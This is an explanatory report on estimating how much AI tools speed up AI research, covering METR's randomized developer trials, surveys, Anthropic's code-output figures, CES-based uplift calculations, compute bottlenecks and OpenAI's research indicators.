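The log model gives every task equal weight, however long it is. If AI cuts a ten-hour task to five hours but stretches a one-hour task to two, the halving and the doubling cancel and β is zero, although the total time has fallen from 11 hours to 7. If AI helps most with long tasks, the model will understate the hours saved.

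### METR's trial of early 2025

Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks came from open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to these projects for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

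Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics experts expected a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts expected 38%. The measured effect was a 19% increase. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Screen recordings show where some of the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues think the developers' deep knowledge of their projects also contributed to the slowdown, because they were already fast without AI and knew much that the AI had no access to. AI didn't slow developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest time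 savings. They could tell roughly which tasks suited AI, but they overestimated how much it would help.

Lack of practice could be another explanation, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but the trial didn't settle this. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having had over 100 hours of experience, and including that person's tasks reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

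Becker and colleagues checked for several flaws that could have produced a false slowdown. Developers left six tasks unfinished with AI and seven without. They broke the ban on AI in only three of 54 recorded tasks. Other ways of calculating the effect also showed a slowdown. But the lower end of the interval is close to zero, and the trial included only 16 people, all working on code they knew well. It also covered only programming, which is one part of a researcher's job.

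Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, before models such as Claude Opus 4, so the trial provides little evidence about current tools. The gap between what participants believed and what the trial measured is still a reason for caution about later surveys, which rely on the same kind of self-report.

### The follow-up and what broke it

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The table converts the percentages from both trials into task speedups.

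| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Task speedup (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. The change between the trials is clearer, because the 1.45-fold improvement from 0.84 to 1.22 is a little over two standard errors if the two estimates are independent. But only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and AI may have helped those ten more or less than it helped the rest. The gap between the returning and new developers is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

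METR considers these estimates an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping by then, mainly because the trial was missing certain developers and tasks. Many of the developers whom AI probably helps most did not take part because they refused to do half of their work without it. Becker and colleagues had expected this. After the first trial, one participant said they were unlikely to join another for the same reason.

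In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes seven of them 1.1 times as fast and the other three 4 times as fast. All ten would take about 14.2 hours with AI instead of 20, a speedup of 1.4. If she keeps the three that AI speeds up most out of the trial, it will measure a speedup of only 1.1, no matter how many tasks of the other kind it includes.

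Lower pay probably made both problems worse. METR paid $50 an hour in the second trial instead of $150, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. But METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up on tasks that take unusually long without AI, the ones they finish will make working without AI look faster than it is, which again lowers the measured speedup. The forecasts correct for difficulty the developers expected, but not for difficulty they discovered while working.

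Time measurements can also be wrong when developers run several agents at once. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on something else while it runs, and some developers found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If a developer runs two tasks side by side for two hours and reports two hours for each, the trial will record four hours of work instead of two and understate the speedup. Reporting only the minutes spent typing prompts could overstate it, because that leaves out time spent checking the result or getting back into the task.

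Two further problems could make the speedup look too large. Some developers said the quality of their finished work, including tests and documentation, differed with and without AI. If the AI-assisted work was worse, part of the time saved came from doing less, though the trial missed part of the benefit if the work was better. Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents, and the hours saved may overstate the value of speeding up tasks chosen because they suit AI.

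METR considers the missing developers and tasks the most serious of these problems. Both make the speedup look too small, so METR reads its estimates as a likely lower bound. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. But that minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI, who matter most to a forecast about AI companies.

The 1.04 that Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound on coding uplift is only a likely lower bound. It is the result for new developers, and chance alone could have produced it even if the true figure for the submitted tasks were 0.95. METR's argument is also about time, so it doesn't give a lower bound on the value of the extra work. METR thinks developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much more.

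### Other trial designs and what they cost

Making a trial shorter and paying more is one way to keep reluctant developers in it. METR expects more people to follow the rules in a short, intensive trial. Paying 57 developers for a 40-hour week costs $114,000 at $50 an hour and $342,000 at $150. A short trial also can't include projects that take months, and it gives people little time to adapt to a new tool.

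Experimenters can instead choose the task themselves, so that participants can't withhold the ones that suit AI best. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) used this design to test GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. Programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with Copilot took 56% less time, a speedup of about 2.3. Becker and colleagues object that this task was much simpler than most software development and probably resembled code in the AI's training data. The choice of task can therefore determine the result. The trial also has to compare different people, whose skills vary, because one person can't do the same task twice as if it were new.

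METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 also used a fixed task, and it gave every participant a model, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without AI. Researchers can keep using this design as long as participants are willing to work with the older model.

Researchers would have to multiply the results of several such trials to estimate the speedup over using no AI, and the errors would build up. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.2 in log time, the product of four independent estimates has a standard error of 0.4 in log time. The 95% interval would then run from less than half the estimated speedup to more than twice it. The trials would also need to use comparable tasks, since a speedup on one script may not apply to other research.

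A trial can randomly assign people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. METR expects that participants would then withhold fewer tasks but more people would refuse to take part, because someone who won't do half of their work without AI is even less likely to do all of it without AI.

Randomizing people rather than tasks also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 57 developers do 800 tasks, and log times have a standard deviation of 0.7 across tasks. By the sample-size formula for noisy comparisons, randomizing the tasks would usually detect a speedup of about 1.15. Randomizing the developers instead leaves only about 28 people per group. If developers' average log times have a standard deviation of 0.5, the smallest speedup the experiment could reliably detect is about 1.5.

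Researchers can use records of ordinary work to avoid asking anyone to give up AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It compared the change at firms after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted the tools. Coding productivity rose, but the gains only partly carried through to software output. With AI agents, people took longer to review code, left more comments and sent a larger share of it back for revision.

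This method covers far more people than METR's trials and includes work that a task-level trial leaves out. But firms choose when to adopt AI. If a firm adopts it just as the firm starts growing for other reasons, the comparison will overstate AI's effect.

### Why speed and value come apart

Trials and surveys usually measure how much time AI saves, but a forecast of AI progress depends on how much it increases the value of people's work. The two can differ greatly when people do "Cadillac tasks", which they take on only because AI has made them quick.

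Suppose a data dashboard takes a researcher five hours to build without AI and one hour with it. She used to build one a month and now builds three. She gains four hours on the first dashboard. She chose not to build the other two before, so neither was worth five hours of her time, but she builds them now, so each must be worth at least one. She therefore gains between zero and four hours on each of them, for a total of 4 to 12 hours a month. Subtracting the three hours she now spends from the 15 that three dashboards would have taken without AI gives 12 hours, the top of that range.

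The two limits correspond to METR's uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. A mathematical note by METR generalizes this argument using a curve that shows how many dashboards she would build depending on how many hours each one takes. Her true gain is the area under the curve between the old number of hours per dashboard and the new one.

Uplift measured by time can be far larger than uplift in value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the working week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Measured by time, the week's uplift is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9. If the website is worth no more than the work it replaced, the uplift in value is 1. Uplift in value can also be the larger of the two, because AI may let someone do a more valuable project that was previously out of reach, which a measure of time saved on familiar tasks would miss.

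People can also switch to easier tasks within one category of work, where the switch is harder to see. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. A fivefold speedup on 11% of work gives 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17%. METR doubts that the fivefold speedup applies to everything in each category. A translator may give Claude the passages it handles well and do the rest by hand, so the speedup measured in the chats would overstate how much faster the whole job has become.

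METR's own trials also don't match either measure exactly. Developers chose their tasks knowing that AI would be available for about half of them, so their task lists were probably different from what they would have been without AI or with free use of it.

### METR's survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked separately about speed and value. For speed, it asked how AI had changed the time their tasks took. For value, it asked three questions, including how long they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them.

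The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. METR had expected speed to exceed value and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. On one of the value questions, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027.

Two of the value questions should have produced equivalent answers but didn't, which suggests that people find it hard to put a number on value. METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave answers of 10 or more to at least two value questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims that seemed beyond what agents could do. Another probably had agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value. The remaining two gave too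 little information to judge.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected for the overconfidence found in the first trial, or overcorrected for it. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

The sample for METR's survey was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People who answer a long survey about AI may have unusually strong views on it, but it isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the results.

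Developers in the first trial thought AI had given them a speedup of 1.25, about 1.5 times the measured 0.84. If survey respondents overestimated by the same factor, their median answer of 3 would correspond to a speedup of about 2. But this rough correction is based on 16 people using old tools, and METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with measured times for the same people and tasks. The error could be larger or smaller now that agents do much more of the work.

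Asking people what they would give up to keep AI could provide another check. The median respondent would sacrifice 29% of a month's salary to keep access for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit from an employee's extra output and partly because the answers varied enormously. It suggests instead asking employers what they would accept to give up AI, and taking AI away for a month from some randomly chosen respondents so that they all have a reason to answer carefully.

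### Anthropic's poll of its researchers

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude many extra tasks they took on only because they had AI.

Anthropic thinks the true figure was "somewhat lower" but gives no corrected number. It points out that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains. The company still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times as fast as they could without AI.

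METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now and how long those would take without AI, which would produce the higher of the two time-based measures. The careful wording of the March poll may have reduced this problem, but the answers can't show whether it did. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than researchers judging their own work.

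Anthropic's true figure may also be higher than those in METR's survey or trials because Anthropic's researchers had a new and more capable model, worked at the company that built it, and could use agents heavily every day. The respondents in METR's survey had been using coding agents for only seven months on average. A fourfold gain at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a much smaller one elsewhere, but the poll did not measure how long work took, so it cannot confirm the fourfold gain.

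Work that wouldn't have happened without AI is hard to convert into an uplift figure. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut a class of errors in the company's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. If supervising Claude took that engineer a month, the task speedup was 48. But Anthropic lists this among the work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the company didn't save four years of anyone's time. If it would have spent at most three months of an engineer's time to get rid of the errors, the work was worth at most three times the engineering time it took. Leaving the fixes out of the figure would also be wrong, because they improved the company's systems.

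## From faster tasks to faster research

An AI system that makes one kind of work eight times as fast will speed up research as a whole by much less, because the rest of the work takes as long as before and comes to make up most of the total time. The overall speedup depends on how the parts of research fit together and on whether people change what they do once one part becomes quick.

### Amdahl's law

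Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole job when one part of it gets faster. If that part took up a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When several parts change, the denominator becomes the sum of each part's share divided by its speedup. For example, a hypothetical project takes ten weeks without AI.

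| Part of the project | Weeks without AI | Speedup from AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Waiting for training runs | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Writing up | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Whole project | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |

Doubling the coding speed again would save only a quarter of a week. Even if coding were instant, the work would still take 5.5 weeks, a speedup of 1.82. Cutting the wait for training runs from three weeks to two would now save four times as much time as doubling the coding speed.

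Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher does the same project, with the same amount of each kind of work, one part after another. In practice she might start a second project while a training run is in progress, or code five versions of an idea when she used to have time for only one. If the extra work is worth something, the law underestimates her gain.

### Two production functions

Economists describe such changes with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Let q_c be the amount of code a researcher produces and q_o the amount of everything else, both set to 1 before AI. The Cobb-Douglas function is

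Y = q_c^β × q_o^(1−β)

where Y is research output and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. A 1% rise in code raises output by about β%, however much code there already is. Extra code therefore never becomes worthless, and output has no ceiling. The uplift formula M^β, already used for the invented researcher's week, follows from this function when code grows by a factor M and the rest stays the same.

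The constant-elasticity (CES) function adds a number, σ, for how well code and other work can replace each other:

Y = [β × q_c^ρ + (1−β) × q_o^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The number σ is called the elasticity of substitution. When the time needed to write a given amount of code falls by 1% relative to other work, a researcher who divides her time well will raise her ratio of code to other work by σ%. At σ = 0, she needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. At high values, code can replace almost all her other work.

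If AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive and she divides her time in the best way, her uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 rules out substitution and gives 1 / (β/g + 1 − β). This is Amdahl's law, the most pessimistic case of the CES formula.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, where merging means adding finished code to the company's shared codebase. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Elsewhere, the same article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which changes the figure slightly because output per engineer stayed flat through 2024 and rose in 2025. Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures the quantity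 of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR worked out in a July 2026 note what this rise implies for researcher uplift. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half of their time coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. Cobb-Douglas then gives the square root of 8, or 2.83. Nobody knows the true elasticity, so Kwa also tried other values of σ, using a relation that follows from the CES formulas:

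M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

In the table below, the second column gives the uplift if we know only that people code eight times as fast (g = 8). The other columns are based on Kwa's assumption that people produce eight times as much code (M = 8).

| σ | Uplift if coding is 8 times as fast | Uplift if code output is 8 times as large | Coding speedup this requires | Share of time then spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
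| 0 | 1.78 | impossible | | |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.75 | 23 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the uplift in the second column doubles, while the uplift in the third changes by 6%. Output is more informative than speed because it also reflects how people chose to spend their time. If extra code were of little use without more of everything else, researchers would have moved their time out of coding. Producing eight times the code would then have required an enormous coding speedup, which would have freed many hours for other work. If code could easily replace other work, they would have spent nearly all their time coding and needed a speedup of only about 5. The uplift is roughly the same in both cases.

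Code output also sets a lower limit on σ. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, the time that AI frees could at most double the other work, so researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code output rules this case out, unless much of the code is waste. Kwa thinks it unlikely that Anthropic's researchers code more than 23 times as fast as before or spend less than 17% of their time coding, which means σ is at least 0.5. Anthropic could settle this by measuring how its researchers divide their time.

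The estimate is this stable partly by luck, because σ has almost no effect when M is close to e², or about 7.4, and M here is 8. If code output rose to 20 times the baseline, the same formulas would give an uplift from 3.4 at σ = 0.5 to 6.0 at σ = 2. The method will therefore become less precise as code output grows.

The uplift depends far more on the share of time spent coding than on σ. Kwa assumed a share of one half because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. Under Cobb-Douglas, a share of one third gives an uplift of 2, and a share of 70% gives 4.3.

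### What the extra code is worth

AI may speed up routine, low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa models this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, the eightfold rise would mean speedups of 23 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code. Uplift would then be 2.49, and it would be between 2.33 and 2.66 over the range of splits Kwa finds plausible.

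AI can also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Kwa estimates that they added 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57), but calls this estimate "sketchy". Dividing the 8-fold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. The model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, so this correction alone could bring the uplift below 2.

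Kwa doubts that the true correction is much larger than 2. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 should be real. But this argument gives little evidence about the initial 2.5-fold rise. If that rise came entirely from wordier code, the real overall rise would be 3.2-fold and Cobb-Douglas would give an uplift of 1.8.

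Some of the code people write with AI works well but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The CES formula already allows for code becoming less valuable as people write more of it, but only if they stop when their time would be better spent elsewhere. Such code still has some value, since people think it worth the time it takes with AI. If AI makes it at most 25 times as fast to write, it must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as core code that takes equally long by hand.

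People may also code because building things with agents can be more fun than reading papers or planning, or because company policy encourages it. This objection is more serious than the one about wordiness, because the whole case for using output depends on inferring what code is worth from people's choices. If they write code for its own sake, a large rise in output no longer shows that the code was valuable, and the distortion probably grows as coding gets easier.

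Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, accepts that an uplift of 2 for a single researcher is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has almost no value, the real rise in output is closer to 2.5-fold, which would make uplift about 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic divides total code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months, so the average depends on how many occasional coders there are.

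Errors that make the estimate too low are easier to overlook. For example, Kwa's calculation leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis. If AI made all of that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### From researchers to the whole company

Faster researchers still have to share a limited number of chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a rough formula for combining the two:

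overall speedup = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is *serial* researcher uplift, meaning that everyone does everything L times as fast, which speeds up research more than having L times as many people would. C is the factor by which computing power for research grows. Overall research speedup is defined with computing power held fixed, so C = 1. Doubling the pace of research then takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 gives an overall speedup of 1.77, and an uplift of 2.5 gives 1.66.

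This helps explain an apparent contradiction at Anthropic. Its engineers merge eight times as much code, but the company wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, that the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. It added that the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering work, with less effect on research judgment.

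The two statements are consistent, especially when the dates are matched. The eightfold figure is for April to June, after the system card came out, and the figure for the last full quarter before it was 5.8 times the baseline. If half the time goes to coding, that implies an uplift of 2.4 and an overall speedup of 1.6. Dividing the amount of code by 1.83 to correct for wordiness lowers the speedup to 1.4. Both speedups are below 2, though whether 1.6 is "well short" of it is a matter of judgment.

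Anthropic's poll of its researchers is harder to fit in, because the median answer of 4 would give an overall speedup of 2.1. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one plain reading of such an answer, which is that the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour. On that reading, either the median answer was too high or computing power limits progress more than Greenblatt's formula allows.

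#### What counts as progress

The result also depends on what "progress" includes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, counts everything that makes models more capable, including larger training runs. AI speeds up the discovery of better methods but doesn't directly supply more chips for training. Suppose better methods contribute a units of progress a year and larger training runs contribute c. To double the total, methods have to improve m times as fast as before, where

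m × a + c = 2 × (a + c), so m = 2 + c/a

If methods and training runs contribute equally, m is 3, and if methods contribute twice as much, it is 2.5. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally in finding better methods, so researcher uplift has to be the square of m. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the uplift needed to double total progress at about 4 to 9.

By this definition, the code figure for early 2026 implies a total speedup of only 1.3 to 1.4, well short of a doubling. Cotra adds that the uplift needed to sustain a doubled pace rises as the easy ideas run out, and might reach around 10 after several months of accelerated progress.

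#### Later statements

Anthropic has since come closer to claiming a doubling. Its public Risk Report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up research by a large amount, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

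In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, put the speedup at 1.5 or more.

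According to Cotra, Anthropic's current threshold requires that capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause of the change. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already met it.

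Code output alone probably can't account for a doubling of total progress. Kwa's extrapolation puts code output a little above 10 times the baseline by the end of June, which implies a researcher uplift of about 3.2. That gives an overall speedup of 1.9 with Greenblatt's formula but only 1.4 to 1.5 with Cotra's broader definition. If AI has doubled total progress, it must be helping a great deal with work other than coding, or bottlenecks must be weaker than these formulas assume.

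### How tight the bottlenecks are

Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which more labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. Labour may be a poorer substitute in real research. The table uses his weights of 0.55 and 0.45 in the CES formula, with computing power held fixed.

| Elasticity between labour and computing power | Overall speedup if researcher uplift is 2.83 | Researcher uplift needed to double the pace | Highest possible speedup |
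|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 1 (Greenblatt) | 1.77 | 3.5 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.89 | 3.1 | no limit |

At today's uplift, the choice of elasticity changes the estimated research speedup by about a fifth. The choice matters far more for forecasts of runaway progress, because with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could raise the pace of research beyond 2.2 times without more chips. A current uplift figure is weak evidence about whether progress could run away or would hit such a limit.

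There are several reasons to expect tight bottlenecks. Anthropic warns that if Claude writes code faster than people can review it, review will limit the pace. Choosing what to work on could become another limit. A commenter on the forum copy of Kwa's note reported testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average academic scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. They note that gains concentrated in a few activities may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain slow. Scientists also followed up on about a third of the answers, for example to ask for corrections, which also takes time. However, these were academics in many fields, and AI researchers with coding agents may use AI more broadly.

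One argument for looser bottlenecks is that researchers adapt to them. Researchers who code quickly but have to wait for chips can spend the spare time on smaller, better-planned experiments, and AI can help with that. In the TasteVal contest, the best human experts needed 2.3 times as much processor time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score. If this held for all of a company's experiments, it would be equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips, which would give a further speedup of 1.45 under Greenblatt's formula. TasteVal used small tasks on a single chip, so the real saving could be far smaller.

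Anthropic also argues that large new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. AI may also come to supply some of the ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI staff discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, staff said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining.

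METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop the acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong this finding is.

A company can also ease a shortage of chips by buying more. Kwa estimates that computing power for AI is tripling every year. With Greenblatt's exponents, that would speed up research by a factor of about 1.6 each year without any help from AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) argues that uplift gives a company a strong reason to buy more chips for research, since each chip is worth more to researchers who can use it faster. Counting the growth in research compute would cut AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. The observed pace of research could therefore double even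 if AI's overall speedup were well below 2.

### OpenAI's indicators

OpenAI has published a wider set of figures than Anthropic's count of merged code. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a snapshot from September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), in November.

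The figures measure inputs (what the company puts into research), activity (what people and agents do), or results (whether the work succeeds). The later figures come from The Rundown AI's account of the November report.

| Indicator | Figures | Type | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time of agents | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August; 5.7 per researcher per day in October | Input | Researchers use agents heavily |
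| Agent use of the median researcher, at list prices | Over $600 a day in mid-August; $2,400 in October | Input | Use is growing fast and is not confined to a few enthusiasts |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest in August since counting began in January 2025 | Activity | People run more experiments |
| Requests for help in a main support channel | Falling during 2026 | Activity | Agents probably do some of the troubleshooting |
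| Success on delegated tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% in March; 46% in October | Result | Agents finish more of the work that people give them |
| Success on delegated tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% in March; 35% in October | Result | The same, for longer tasks |

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time than its research staff worked. Reaching 3.1 does not mean that the company has gained three extra researchers for each one it employs. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full workday to the count, and an agent that finishes a job in half the time adds half as much. The number could therefore rise without any uplift, or fall while uplift rises. Even useful agents add labour in parallel, which is worth less than making each person faster.

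The number of experiments is closer to research output, but OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew. If chips and experiments both doubled, AI may have added nothing. An AI that chose better experiments could also make progress with fewer of them, so the count could fall while research sped up. OpenAI's November report lists experiments and lines of code as outputs, but for estimating uplift they are better treated as measures of activity, since neither shows that the company learned more or built a better model.

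#### What success rates can tell

Success rates come closest to measuring useful work, but doubling the success rate is not the same as doubling a researcher's speed. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes her half an hour, and when the agent fails, she does the task herself. At a success rate of 23%, she needs 2.8 hours on average, a speedup of 1.07. At 46%, she needs 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4.

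The November rates count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention, so they leave out tasks on which an agent saved time with some help. In the September snapshot, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. That snapshot used estimated human working time as a stand-in for difficulty. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the published rates are too high.

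The mix of tasks changed as well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. If researchers moved from giving agents 30% checks and 70% inference code to giving them 60% checks and 40% inference code, the average success rate would rise from 41% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers do gain from learning what to delegate, but the gain will level off once they have learned it. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the work agents fail at will take up a growing share of people's time. High-level planning was still only a tiny part of what agents wrote at OpenAI in August.

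One figure in the November report comes close to an uplift estimate. The Rundown AI describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that means 60% of the team with agents would get as much done as the whole team without them, the agents are equivalent to multiplying headcount by 1/0.6, or 1.67. Making people faster helps more than adding people, so the equivalent researcher uplift is lower still, and Greenblatt's formula would give an overall speedup of at most 1.3. These figures again rest on people's guesses rather than measured times, and the team without frontier agents may still have older AI tools. Even so, the answers at OpenAI about giving up colleagues imply a much lower figure than the answers at Anthropic about output.

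## Inferring uplift from the pace of AI progress

Task timings, code counts and surveys have to be converted into an effect on research as a whole, and the estimate depends heavily on how this is done. Another approach is to measure how fast models are improving, subtract the improvement that larger training runs, more staff and more experiments would have brought anyway, and attribute part of the remainder to AI. This doesn't require anyone to work without AI, and the result includes every kind of help that AI gives. But the remainder also includes the effects of everything else that changed, so AI's share is hard to isolate.

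### The accounting identity

Let G be the pace of progress, measured in doublings per year of effective compute (the computing power that older methods would have needed to train an equally good model). Larger training runs contribute K doublings a year, and better methods contribute the rest, M:

G = K + M

Now compare a recent period (1) with an earlier one (0). Methods may be improving faster because of more staff (a factor H), more computing power for experiments (X), AI (A), or anything else (R):

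M₁ / M₀ = H × X × A × R

Substituting G − K for M and solving for A gives

A = [(G₁ − K₁) / (G₀ − K₀)] / (H × X × R)

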